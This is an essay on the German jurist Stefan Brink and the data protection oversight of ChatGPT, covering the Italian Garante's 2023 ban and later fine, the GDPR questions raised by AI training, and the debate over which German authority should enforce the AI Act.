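# Stefan Brink on data protection oversight of ChatGPT and the AI Act

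## Stefan Brink's career and the laws he comments on

Stefan Brink (born 1966 in Kaiserslautern) is a German jurist who ran the data protection authority of the state of Baden-Württemberg from 2017 to 2022. Since 2023 he has led wida, the Wissenschaftliches Institut für die Digitalisierung der Arbeitswelt, an independent institute in Berlin that studies how digital technology changes work. His contributions to the debate on artificial intelligence (AI) include an open letter to OpenAI about its chatbot ChatGPT and comments on which German authority should supervise AI. He approaches the subject as a data protection lawyer. The two EU laws most important for understanding his comments are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the processing of personal data since May 2018, and the AI Act of 2024, which sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk.

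### Career

Brink studied law in Mainz, Heidelberg, Dijon and Paris and took his doctorate in Speyer under Hans Herbert von Arnim, a public lawyer known for attacking how German parties finance themselves. According to a CV for a Basel conference, Datenschutzbeauftragter Basel-Stadt's *Stefan Brink* (2023), he then worked for the research service of the Rhineland-Palatinate parliament, sat as a judge at the administrative court in Koblenz, and assisted Justice Reinhard Gaier in the First Senate of the Federal Constitutional Court. In 1983 that senate had derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the German constitution, and German data protection law is still based on that right.

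In 2008 he moved from judging public authorities to working in one. Until 2016 he headed private-sector data protection at the Rhineland-Palatinate commissioner's office, where he supervised companies. From 2012 he was also the state's deputy commissioner for freedom of information, the field of law that gives citizens access to official files.

Baden-Württemberg's parliament elected Brink state commissioner on 1 December 2016 (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *20. Sitzung*, 2016). The Greens, who governed with the Christian Democrats, had nominated him, although he belongs to the liberal FDP, which was in opposition. He received 108 of 125 votes. The two governing parties held 89 seats, so at least 19 members from outside the coalition voted for him. His six-year term began on 1 January 2017, according to the law firm BRANDI's newsletter, *Informationen zum Datenschutz* (2021).

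Germany has no single data protection authority. A federal commissioner supervises federal bodies and the telecoms and postal companies. Each of the sixteen states has its own authority for its public bodies and most companies based there, except Bavaria, which divides the work between two. In the lecture slides *Wie erfüllen die deutschen Aufsichtsbehörden ihre Aufgaben gegenüber der öffentlichen Verwaltung?*, Brink (2023) put the German total at 18 or more. The higher figures include the separate supervisors of bodies such as churches and broadcasters, which fall outside the state commissioner's remit, according to the town of Gerlingen's *Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*.

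This arrangement may not last. In May 2026 Baden-Württemberg's new coalition of Greens and Christian Democrats endorsed plans to pool powers in data protection supervision. Frank Spaeing, chair of the privacy association Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, was disappointed. The headline of the association's statement, *Baden-Württemberg* (2026), raises the possibility that the state is abolishing the protection of digital rights altogether.

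### How he used his powers

The GDPR took effect in the second year of Brink's term. In *Drei Jahre DSGVO* (2021), a podcast from the commissioner's office, LfDI Baden-Württemberg, the host Wolfram Barner recalled that many clubs and companies had doubted they could follow all the rules and had feared the fines. His impression was that Brink had spent the first two years mostly explaining the new law.

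In June 2020 Brink's authority fined AOK Baden-Württemberg, a statutory health insurer, €1.24 million (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2020). Between 2015 and 2019 the AOK ran prize draws and collected entrants' contact details and the names of their insurers. It meant to send advertising only to those who had consented, but its guidelines and staff training failed to exclude everyone else. It used the data of more than 500 people for advertising without their consent, so the fine came to a little under €2,500 per person.

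The authority treated the case as a failure of security measures under Article 32 of the GDPR. Fines for such failures are capped at €10 million or 2% of annual turnover, half the cap for breaches of the regulation's basic principles. The authority gave the AOK credit for stopping all its marketing as soon as it learned of the accusation, setting up a task force and rewriting its consent forms. It also took care that the fine would not endanger the insurer's statutory work during the Covid pandemic. "Our aim is not to issue fines which are as high as possible", Brink said in the English version published by EFDPO, a European federation of data protection officers, as *Baden-Wuerttemberg State Commissioner imposes fine on AOK Baden-Wuerttemberg*. He said he wanted a good and appropriate level of protection.

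Three months later he acted against the city of Tübingen, which kept a list of "conspicuous" asylum seekers so that municipal staff could protect themselves. Most of the people listed had allegedly committed acts of violence. Much of the information came from the police, who have to report certain matters to the city's immigration office. Brink prohibited the city from using these police data for the list and ordered it to delete what it had already entered.

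His reasoning in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörde untersagt Stadt Tübingen Liste der „auffälligen“ Asylbewerber* (2020) rests on purpose limitation, the rule that whoever collects data for one purpose may not simply use them for another. The police hand over these reports only for decisions under immigration law. Using them for a warning list would have required an explicit statutory basis, and none existed. The city had also failed to show that the people on the list posed a concrete danger to staff, and no prosecutor or court had examined the accusations before the city listed them.

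Boris Palmer, Tübingen's mayor, had made the opposing case a year earlier in a letter to the state's interior minister, *Strukturierter Informationsaustausch über gewaltbereite Asylbewerber*. Citing crime statistics, he wrote that about 50,000 repeat offenders, some 3% of the refugees who had come since 2014, accounted for two thirds of the 165,000 offences with refugee suspects. He argued that serious violence almost always has a history, and that a city that knows this history can take precautions, such as not leaving a social worker alone with a client. In the Austrian town of Dornbirn, an asylum seeker had killed the head of the social welfare office at work. Palmer thought the city could not meet Brink's demand for a reasoned risk assessment of every person on the list, because this would require psychological reports that it could neither lawfully obtain nor afford.

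Palmer's figures give him a serious argument that such a list is useful, but Brink's order concerned whether the law permitted it. In his letter, Palmer asked the minister to clarify state law if existing law did not fully cover the practice. A week after the authority announced the ban, he also asked the federal interior minister to create the legal conditions for such exchanges, according to ministerial correspondence on the transparency portal FragDenStaat (*Schreiben von Herrn Oberbürgermeister Palmer vom 13. Oktober 2020*, 2020). These requests suggest that he may have been unsure of his legal basis.

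It was the first time Brink had used this power against a municipality. Before the GDPR, German administrative law generally barred a supervisory authority from interfering in the official business of another public body unless a statute specifically allowed it. Brink could not have fined the municipality, because the state's data protection law exempts public authorities from fines unless they compete in a market, as the AOK does for members. His 2023 slides list the supervisor's tools in order of severity, from public information and advice, through warnings and binding orders, to fines. He also advocated supervising public bodies differently from companies.

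Data protection lawyers disagree about how far up that ladder a regulator should go. On leaving office, Brink told the news site netzpolitik.org that he had never wanted to become European champion in fines, and according to the teaser on the site's *Schlagwort* page, he considers fines overrated. Others see the GDPR as a nearly perfect law whose one defect is weak enforcement. *Meinungsaustausch* (2022), a column in the privacy journal PinG, describes that camp and mentions that Brink had irritated some readers by publishing a rather critical text on data protection law with the Christian Democrat MEP Axel Voss and others. Brink's two best-known cases don't settle the dispute. The AOK corrected its practices quickly, but under threat of a penalty. In Tübingen, the authority was still waiting for some of the files after eighteen months of letters and an on-site meeting, and it took an order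 to make progress.

In July 2022, while Brink was still in office, his authority held a week of public events on AI and data protection, with sessions on work, health, security and feelings. He said in the announcement, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2022), that he wanted to question experts, learn, and pass the knowledge on to citizens, companies and public bodies that would soon have to deal with the technology. The same press release describes the GDPR as friendly to progress, a law under which Europe can use data and still protect people's rights.

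Brink left office at the end of 2022. According to netzpolitik.org, he and the state government had apparently failed to agree on how his authority should develop. He had clashed with the government before, when he judged parts of its anti-terror package unconstitutional. Jan Ulrich Wacke, his acting successor, credited him in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2022* (2022) with a cooperative leadership style and with bringing the office into the GDPR era. The detectives' association BDK said on his departure that it had often agreed with him, though one need not always agree. Tobias Keber took over in July 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before Brink's term ended. Since January 2023, he has spoken about it as an outside expert without regulatory powers.

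### Where he speaks now

His most regular outlet is "Follow the Rechtsstaat", a podcast of the journal PinG that he hosts with the Berlin lawyer Niko Härting. (*Rechtsstaat* means a state under the rule of law.) They discuss new judgments and bills, often on surveillance or access to official files. My Podcast Data's catalogue entry, *PinG-Podcast "Follow the Rechtsstaat"*, lists more than 200 episodes, the earliest without Brink.

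In November 2024 Brink reported there on a hearing he had attended at the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body in which national data protection authorities agree on how to read the GDPR. The Irish authority had asked the board about AI training at Meta. The episode's summary includes the questions of whether AI models contain personal data and whether training a model unlawfully also makes every later use of it unlawful, but it doesn't include Brink's answers.

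He also co-edits the *BeckOK Datenschutzrecht*, an online commentary on data protection law from the Munich publisher C.H. Beck. German commentaries explain a statute article by article, and judges and lawyers consult them when its wording is unclear, so their editors can influence how the law is interpreted. He gives talks as well, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) profile *Stefan Brink* lists a 2025 session on simplifying Europe's data laws.

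### What the GDPR demands

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. This includes a name, or a customer number if someone can trace it back to the customer. The duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation or person who decides why and how to process the data.

A controller first needs a legal basis. Article 6 lists six, including the person's consent, the performance of a contract with that person, and a legal obligation. The most flexible is legitimate interests, in Article 6(1)(f). It allows a company to process data without consent if the company pursues a legitimate interest, needs the data for it, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. Much of the argument over AI training is about this clause.

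A controller that has a legal basis must also tell people what happens to their data, keep the data accurate, and stick to the purpose for which it collected them. People can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them (Article 15), have errors corrected (Article 16) and, under certain conditions, have the data erased (Article 17). They can also claim damages. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that even a brief loss of control over one's data can count as harm, though it put the damages at around €100. Brink and Härting discussed the ruling on the podcast.

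Under Recital 4 of the GDPR, which Brink's former authority often quotes, the right to data protection must be balanced against other fundamental rights, so it does not rule out every use of data.

### The AI Act, and one chatbot under both laws

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, software that infers employees' emotions at work. It classes other systems as high-risk, including AI for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Their makers have to manage risks, document the system, check the quality of the training data and make human oversight possible, and the organisations using them have duties too. The main requirement for chatbots and deepfakes is disclosure. There are hardly any duties for most other systems, such as spam filters. Separate rules cover general-purpose models like the ones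 behind ChatGPT.

Suppose a furniture retailer in Stuttgart adds a chatbot to its website, using an outside supplier's language model. A customer, Anna Weber, types in her name and asks why her wardrobe hasn't arrived.

Under the GDPR the retailer is the controller. It can rely on its contract with Weber as the legal basis, since it needs her name to find the order. It must give her a privacy notice. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Informationen gemäß Art. 13 DS-GVO* (2018), the notice Brink's authority gave its own job applicants, includes the controller's name, the purpose and the legal basis. A later notice, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Datenschutzhinweis* (2022), also covers transfers to other countries and automated decisions. Both points matter for a chatbot whose language model may run on American servers.

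If the bot wrongly tells Weber that she cancelled the order, the retailer has an accuracy problem. If the retailer passes her chat to the supplier to train the next model, the rule that decided the Tübingen case applies. She gave her name to get a wardrobe, and training is a new purpose that needs its own justification. Training also makes erasure harder, because the retailer can delete the chat from its database, but the trained model has no row with Weber's name to remove.

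The AI Act requires much less here. The supplier must design the bot so that customers learn they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. But if the retailer uses the same model to rank job applications, it is operating a high-risk system, even though the software and the kind of data (names, a few lines of text) have barely changed.

Either law can apply without the other. A customer spreadsheet falls under the GDPR but not the AI Act, while an AI system that detects cracks in wooden boards involves no personal data. Where both apply, complying with one does not excuse a breach of the other, because the AI Act expressly leaves the GDPR unchanged. Weber would take a complaint about false data to the state commissioner in Stuttgart. A complaint about a chatbot presented as human would go mainly to the Federal Network Agency, the telecoms and energy regulator and Germany's central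 market surveillance authority for AI.

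## ChatGPT under the GDPR: demand answers or ban it

On 30 March 2023, three months after Brink left office, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT until the authority had finished investigating. OpenAI then blocked the service in Italy. In April, Brink and two co-authors published an open letter to the company. They called the Italian ban premature but thought OpenAI owed Europe an explanation of its product.

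### The open letter

Brink wrote *Open letter to the US company Open AI* with Rolf Schwartmann, who headed a media law research centre in Cologne and chaired the data protection association GDD, and Axel Voss, the Christian Democrat MEP who was handling the AI Act for his parliamentary group. They argue that the EU uses technologies after a democratic decision in their favour, and sometimes only within limits, not just because the technologies exist or somebody hopes to gain from them. Companies and public bodies that use ChatGPT are responsible for that use under data protection law, so they need facts about it, which OpenAI has not supplied. OpenAI should therefore explain the product soon, they say. Otherwise, the company and its users will risk fines, and OpenAI will also risk a ban.

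The opening claim is too broad as a description of European law. Most technologies reach the market without anyone voting on them, and the AI Act imposes almost no duties on most AI systems. The claim fits the GDPR better, because the GDPR forbids processing personal data without a legal basis. But the argument doesn't depend on this claim. The point about responsible users matters more, and the German authorities later took the same position. In May 2024 their joint conference, which includes LfDI Baden-Württemberg, published guidance for organisations that use AI. Under that guidance, an organisation that buys in a chatbot must make sure that the supplier gives it enough information for its own privacy notices, and that mistakes in training do not affect its own processing. For example, the furniture retailer in Stuttgart can't tell Anna Weber where her chat goes unless its supplier discloses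 this.

The letter contains a long list of demands, and they don't all have the same legal footing.

| What OpenAI should disclose | GDPR duty behind it |
|---|---|
| Origin of the training data | Article 14: a controller that gets data from elsewhere must tell people the source |
| Parameters used in programming the bot | Mostly none. People can ask about the "logic involved" only for certain automated decisions |
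| Purposes, and who processes and stores the data | Purpose limitation (Article 5) and the privacy notice (Articles 13 and 14) |
| How the service pays for itself | None directly, though selling data or advertising would be a further purpose |
| Whether it anonymises or pseudonymises what users type | Data minimisation (Article 5) and security (Article 32) |
| Who is liable for false or illegal output | Accuracy (Article 5) and damages (Article 82) if the output concerns a person; otherwise other laws |

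The authors also raise job losses, fake news and intellectual property, which are mostly matters for other laws. Even where the GDPR requires disclosure, a company owes it to the people concerned, its business customers and the authorities. Brink could have compelled an answer a few months earlier, but as a private author he could only ask for one.

### The case for the Italian order

The Garante's investigation began with a bug that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats on 20 March 2023. The bug may also have exposed paying subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details, and OpenAI wrote to 440 people in Italy about it. On 30 March the Garante's president issued the order under an urgency procedure.

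Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four findings behind the order: OpenAI had not informed people properly, it had no proper legal basis for training on their data, ChatGPT gave out false information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages. The Garante could establish much of this without any knowledge of neural networks. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the investigation, describes the privacy policy in force at the time, which OpenAI had published only in English and had not linked where new users could read it before entering their data. The policy did not mention non-users whose data had gone into ChatGPT's training. OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13, but the site had no filter to keep them out.

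A controller must choose a legal basis before it starts processing personal data. The earliest sign of one in OpenAI's documents was a draft dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI replied that the GDPR had not applied to it before 30 November 2022, because it offered nothing to people in the EU, and that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview and had not expected it to become a mass product. That may explain the delay, but by then the service had been available to Europeans for four months.

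The Garante also had reason to act quickly. Its investigation took nineteen months, and OpenAI could have carried on unchanged during that time without an interim order.

### Was the ban premature?

Brink and his co-authors object that no regulator yet properly understood what OpenAI was offering or how it worked. They add that the state should not act "out of the blue", which is a slightly misleading translation. The German version, *Offener Brief an das US-Unternehmen Open AI als Entwickler des Textroboters ChatGPT*, has *ins Blaue hinein*, a phrase German lawyers use for investigations without concrete grounds, so the charge is that the Garante acted blindly.

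Lutz Hasse, then the state commissioner in Thuringia, took a similar view. In TLfDI's *ChatGPT* (2023), a press release of 14 April, he explained that the German authorities would first ask OpenAI about its data sources, its algorithms and whether it shared data with commercial third parties. He believed the rule of law required this order.

Under the GDPR, a regulator can stop a system without fully understanding it. Article 5(2) requires the controller to be able to prove that it complies, and Article 58 lets an authority demand information and impose a temporary or permanent ban. If authorities had to wait until they understood a product, a company could protect itself by withholding information.

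This defence only works if the authority has already asked its questions, but the Garante sent its questions about how ChatGPT works on 4 April, five days after the order. OpenAI's main reply is dated 19 May, about three weeks after ChatGPT came back online in Italy, so the Garante imposed and lifted the ban without that reply. Brink and his co-authors have a point here, because OpenAI had not yet refused to answer anything at the end of March.

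The objection is strong for roughly half of the order, where the findings were hard to judge without more information. Missing notices and a missing age check are visible on a website, and whether OpenAI had chosen a legal basis is also a simple question. It is much harder to judge whether legitimate interests could justify the training, since that requires knowing what data went in and what safeguards existed. False output is also hard to assess, because the legal assessment depends partly on what the company can correct. A short deadline for fixing the notices and the age check, combined with a formal demand for information, would probably have addressed the objection.

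The letter also includes a complaint that counts against its own conclusion. According to the letter, nobody outside OpenAI knows for what purposes the software uses the data people enter. If so, the users didn't know either, and OpenAI was already breaching its duty to inform them.

### Did Italy ask for the impossible?

Niko Härting, Brink's podcast partner, criticised the order for a different reason: in *Tutti Frutti guaranteed*, he considered the Garante's demands impossible to meet. He argued that training data almost always include some personal data, and that asking everyone concerned for consent would end AI applications in Europe. That left legitimate interests as a legal basis, and the Garante had not explained why OpenAI could not rely on them. He suspected that it wanted OpenAI to notify each person separately. He also pointed out that every AI application makes mistakes, and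 that nobody had yet argued that each inaccuracy justifies an immediate ban. For this he cited the data protection commentary that Brink co-edits. He found no duty to verify users' ages in Article 8 of the GDPR, which concerns children's consent.

Two weeks after the order, the Garante published its conditions for lifting it, which were milder than Härting had feared. According to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI could choose between consent and legitimate interests for training on users' data, though the Garante reserved the right to review the choice. A website notice and a media information campaign would suffice instead of individual letters. OpenAI had to correct false statements about people or, where that was technically impossible, delete the data. With this last condition, the Garante effectively accepted that a language model can't be error-free. Härting's criticism of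 the 30 March order is fair, because the order left OpenAI guessing what would satisfy the authority, but it applies much less to the April conditions.

### What OpenAI changed and what it disclosed

On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had carried out the first seven of nine measures, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. The company had published a notice about training and named legitimate interests as its legal basis. Users could now opt out of having their chats used for training. New users had to enter a date of birth, and OpenAI later hired the British firm Yoti to verify ages. Correcting false statements remained a problem, and OpenAI promised more research on it. The form for objecting to training was open to users throughout Europe, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* mentions, so people in Germany also benefited from the Italian order.

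OpenAI's answers to the Garante contain many of the facts that Brink and his co-authors wanted. In November 2023 the company stated that more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources, such as the web archive Common Crawl, and that the rest was licensed or produced in-house. It said it had left out websites with large amounts of personal data and used software to remove personal details at a later stage. It argued that it could not exclude personal data altogether, because a model needs such data to learn how language works and to answer questions. OpenAI also said that it did not use personal data for advertising or profiling, and that if it could not correct a false statement about someone, it blocked the information from the output.

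Some of OpenAI's answers gave little detail. For example, when the Garante asked whether OpenAI had tools to detect names, places and dates in the training text, and how it handled them, OpenAI referred back to its previous answer. Still, the Garante had the power to impose fines, and it obtained more information than an open letter could be expected to.

The German authorities relied on questionnaires alone. OpenAI's answers to the first one raised new questions. According to *Datenschutzbehörden nehmen ChatGPT gründlich unter die Lupe* (2023), from the law firm Loschelder's newsletter, several authorities then sent a second one, drafted by Dieter Kugelmann, who led their AI task force. It covered sensitive data such as health information, people's rights to access, correct and erase their data, and whether ChatGPT reliably recognises personal data. This procedure is close to the one Brink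 had recommended. It is not known to have led to a fine or a ban.

### The fine and the court in Rome

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach, could not prove that it had chosen a legal basis before training, had informed people poorly and had not checked ages. It also held that OpenAI had not run the campaign the Garante ordered in 2023. The company had placed newspaper advertisements and an interview with its technology chief, Mira Murati, without first agreeing the content with the authority. The Garante did not punish OpenAI for false output, which had been one of the grounds for the ban.

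On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision, including the fine, because the Garante was no longer the competent authority. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the EU country where a company has its main base is the lead regulator for that company's cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was pending, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its main EU base.

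The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by that date. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. It added that the Garante's distinction would force judges to examine the nature of each breach before they knew who was allowed to investigate it. The court did not rule on OpenAI's nine other objections. The judgment concerns the 2024 decision, so it does not settle whether the 2023 ban was lawful or premature.

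*Establish, Then Escape*, a 2026 commentary on the judgment, criticises the result. Ireland had no connection to OpenAI's conduct at the time of the launch, so its authority may have no power over breaches that ended before OpenAI had a base there. If Italy has lost that power and Ireland never had it, nobody can punish those breaches. The commentary gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel. On the Roman court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all these cases by opening an office in one member state.

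This is a serious problem for asking first, and Brink and his co-authors do not discuss it. The longer authorities collect answers, the more time a company has to change its regulator. In November 2023 Loschelder's lawyers still expected the German inquiry to continue even if OpenAI moved to Ireland. The court in Rome noted that other authorities had since handed their files on OpenAI to the Irish authority. An urgent temporary order carries less of this risk, because Article 66 lets national authorities issue one even when another country's authority leads.

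### Do language models contain personal data?

By the time of the Italian fine, the debate had moved from ChatGPT's website to the model behind it. Brink attended the EDPB hearing on 5 November 2024 and left with four questions, which My Podcast Data lists. Do AI models contain personal data? Are legitimate interests a sufficient legal basis for processing such data? How does the weighing of interests work, and who checks it? Does unlawful training "infect" the later use of a model? Brink is not known to have commented on the answers the board gave in December.

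Whether a language model contains personal data matters most, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. In a July 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg authority argued that a language model stores no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens, which are often only fragments of words, and produces numbers that describe how tokens relate to one another, so names are not stored in the model as names. On this view, people can demand corrections to a chatbot's output, but they have no right to have anything erased from the model itself.

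The main argument against Hamburg's position is that researchers have got language models to reproduce passages of their training data word for word, including contact details. A compressed photograph has no recognisable face in its code either, but the right software can restore it. The EDPB (2024) decided against a general rule, so authorities have to examine each model individually. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract that data directly from it, or that its answers would reveal it. The test is sensible but laborious, since somebody has to attack the model to apply it.

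The Hamburg authority seems to have abandoned its position. Pesch (2025) reports, citing two independent sources, that it did so explicitly at a hearing of the Higher Regional Court in Cologne on AI training at Meta. Pesch also points out that the risk of revealing training data depends on the product, and is far lower for a transcription feature in a messaging app than for a public chatbot.

The board accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis, subject to conditions. The weighing of interests depends partly on whether people could expect such a use of their data, where the data came from, and whether they could object. The company carries out this assessment itself, and an authority may review it later. OpenAI's assessment shows the weakness of that arrangement. It was undated when it reached the Garante, so nobody could tell whether OpenAI had weighed the interests before or after training.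 In urgent proceedings in May 2025, the Cologne court accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis and let Meta train on public posts by adult users.

The board was less clear about "infection", meaning whether unlawful training makes a model's later use unlawful too. If the model still contains personal data, authorities must decide case by case. If it is truly anonymous, the earlier breach does not affect its use. Organisations that deploy somebody else's model must make an appropriate check of whether the developer broke the law. The summary on datenrecht.ch describes a stricter duty to prove that the model did not result from unlawful processing, which few OpenAI customers could do.

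The opinion leaves large gaps. The lawyer Sebastian Schulz (2025) lists sensitive data and changes of purpose among the topics the board left out. Both are central to training on text from the open web, where people write about their illnesses for reasons unrelated to AI. The opinion also does not bind courts. The judge in Rome described the board's 2019 opinion as soft law, though authoritative.

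In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment to the GDPR that would confirm legitimate interests as a possible basis for developing and operating AI. Companies would still have to weigh the interests in each case. A German retailer that wants to check a chatbot it has bought also still needs to know where the training data came from, a question Brink and his co-authors asked OpenAI in April 2023.

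## Who should supervise AI in Germany, and with what means

Brink doesn't seem to have said publicly which German authority should enforce the AI Act. He and Härting discussed how to reform data protection supervision in episode 182 of their podcast, and the power of large American technology companies in AI in episode 189, but the summaries on Härting's website list only the topics, not the conclusions. In episode 180, Brink introduced a book on AI and society that he had written with the artist Florian Mehnert. His statements on record are about what an authority needs in order to be effective, and they come from his slides for the Basel conference in November 2023 and his case against PimEyes, a search engine for faces.

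### What the AI Act leaves to Germany

Article 70 of the AI Act requires every member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market or in use. It also requires a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify some of these systems. These authorities must be independent and impartial, and must have enough money and enough staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Within these requirements, a country may give the work to one authority or several, as Schmidl, of the Austrian data protection authority, notes in slides on the Act.

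Article 74(8) restricts this freedom for the most sensitive state uses. It covers high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts and elections, including biometric systems in these fields. One example is software that helps officials decide asylum applications. The supervisor must be either a data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence, which are set out in Articles 41 to 44 of a 2016 EU directive on data protection in policing and criminal justice.

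Germany chose its AI supervisors in a national law, the KI-MIG, which took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline of 2 August 2025. Pappelbaum (2026) reports in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* that an attempt to send the law to the mediation committee of the two federal chambers had failed. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the Federal Network Agency, announced that it was now the market surveillance authority, single point of contact and complaints office for the AI Act. For the uses in Article 74(8), the ministry's draft had proposed an independent chamber within the agency, known as UKIM. The data protection authorities would have had no part in market surveillance of those uses, and they objected.

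### The case for the Federal Network Agency

According to a comment on the draft by the Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute, the ministry gave two reasons for its choice. It wanted to avoid splitting responsibility between authorities, and it thought data protection authorities lacked experience with product regulation.

The second reason is stronger than it may sound. Under the GDPR, an authority usually checks whether a particular organisation may process particular people's data, while a product regulator checks whether a manufacturer has built, tested and documented a system properly for everyone who will use it. Someone can be very good at the first task without ever having checked a manufacturer's test results against a technical standard. The Federal Network Agency has long done the second kind of work for radio equipment.

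Kilian (2026), who assessed the bill for the Bundestag from a business perspective, welcomed the choice because the AI Act needs to be supervised equally closely throughout the country. A company that sells the same hiring software in Munich and Hamburg would deal with one authority. Sombetzki (2025), a critic of the draft, also welcomed a single contact point in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, but she wanted independent and competent supervision of sensitive uses of AI by the state and a compulsory public register of federal authorities' AI systems.

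The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024), a German foundation, compared several federal candidates before the government decided. It ruled out the cartel office and the cybersecurity office because they weren't independent enough. State commissioners enforce the GDPR against most companies, so choosing the federal data protection commissioner would still have left a furniture retailer in Stuttgart with two supervisors, one for its AI and one for its data. This weakened the argument for choosing the federal commissioner, which was that one authority could then consider AI and data protection together.

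The foundation also saw a possible conflict of interest. Authorities under the AI Act are supposed to help companies innovate, for example by running test environments for new systems. A data protection authority that had helped a company develop a product might later have to rule on a complaint about it. This objection is weaker than the first, because the Federal Network Agency also has to both promote and police AI, two tasks included in the full name of the KI-MIG. Brink's authority also both advised and fined companies, which is normal under the GDPR.

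### The case for the data protection authorities

The state authorities protested against the draft in September 2025. Meike Kamp, the Berlin commissioner, argued in their press release that EU law had already settled the matter and that the German legislature could not decide otherwise. According to the Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2025), the draft justified the plan partly on the grounds that data protection authorities focus mainly on protecting fundamental rights. Kamp found this a strange reason to exclude them from such a sensitive area. She has a point, because a supervisor of police software needs that focus, even if it might slow down a company's product launch.

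Her legal argument goes too far, however, because Article 74(8) does allow another authority if it is independent enough. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, argues more carefully from recital 159. In the German text, this recital describes the market surveillance authorities in these fields as having powers that the 2016 directive "conferred" on them. The conference takes the past tense to mean authorities that already had those powers, which in Germany are the data protection authorities. This is good evidence of what the drafters intended, but a recital only helps to interpret an article and cannot remove an option from it. The law professor Philipp Hacker sides with the data protection authorities. At a Science Media Center briefing, he praised the plan for a central coordinating body at the Federal Network Agency, but said that the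 AI Act assigns biometrics, law enforcement, justice and elections to the data protection authorities.

If Article 74(8) does allow an alternative, the draft's legality depends on how independent the chamber would be. Under the 2016 directive, such an authority must be free from outside instructions, have a separate budget, and choose its own staff, who answer only to its members. A chamber inside a larger agency could meet these conditions, but only if it had its own staff and budget and the agency's management could not direct it. In its comment on the draft, Hamburg warns that the European Commission might bring infringement proceedings, and adds that most other member states involve their data protection authorities more.

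The authorities' strongest argument is their experience. The EDPB (2025) lists AI-related guidelines, investigations, corrective measures and some sanctions, as well as work in several test environments. The 2022 report of LfDI Baden-Württemberg offers a good example from policing, though it didn't involve AI. The Stuttgart police wanted to monitor squares in the city centre with 27 cameras. They submitted an analysis showing that crime there stood out from the rest of the city, particularly at night on weekends and before public holidays, and discussed it with Brink's authority. The final plan excluded restaurants and shops from the footage and required recordings to be deleted after 72 hours unless they were needed for an investigation. A supervisor of police AI has to make similar judgments about where surveillance is necessary and how much.

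Federalism complicates a federal solution because the states run most of Germany's police forces. In their reform paper *Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes* (2026), the state data protection authorities (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder) point out that under the constitution only state authorities can supervise data protection in state and municipal bodies. This argument applies only partly to the AI Act, because checking a product that a company sells to the police is different from checking the police. But the Act also imposes duties on the police when they use high-risk systems, and a federal chamber enforcing those duties would be supervising a state authority.

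The data protection authorities keep their existing powers, as the federal commissioner's office reminded the Bundestag in March (BfDI, 2026). If the state police buy face recognition software, the state commissioner will examine how they use it, whichever authority handles market surveillance. Fundamental rights would therefore still have some protection under the draft, but the police would have more than one supervisor. The Federal Network Agency has the better case for supervising companies, but the data protection authorities have the better case for police, border and court systems, since they have to examine much of the same material anyway.

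### Powers, money and knowledge

Both laws give authorities considerable powers. A data protection authority can enter business premises, ban processing, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can inspect the training data and documentation of high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, their source code. Fines for banned uses go up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

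One of Brink's slides in Basel, titled "Aufsicht ohne Mittel?" (supervision without means?), lists six limits on the supervision of public bodies. The legal limits are restrictions on fines, obstacles in state data protection law, and administrative courts that he described as being in a training camp. The practical limits are the "golden rein", the authorities' use of their own resources, and the "shot in the knee". The slide contains only these keywords, but the "golden rein" is a common German expression for control through funding. The slides don't mention AI, but most of the uses in Article 74(8) of the AI Act are by public bodies, so these limits matter there too.

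The government's bill, printed by the Bundestag, puts the Federal Network Agency's annual staff costs for specialist work under the law at €3,678,000. If one post costs between €80,000 and €100,000 a year, that pays for roughly 37 to 46 people. They would supervise all the AI in Germany for which the agency is responsible, from hiring software to chatbots.

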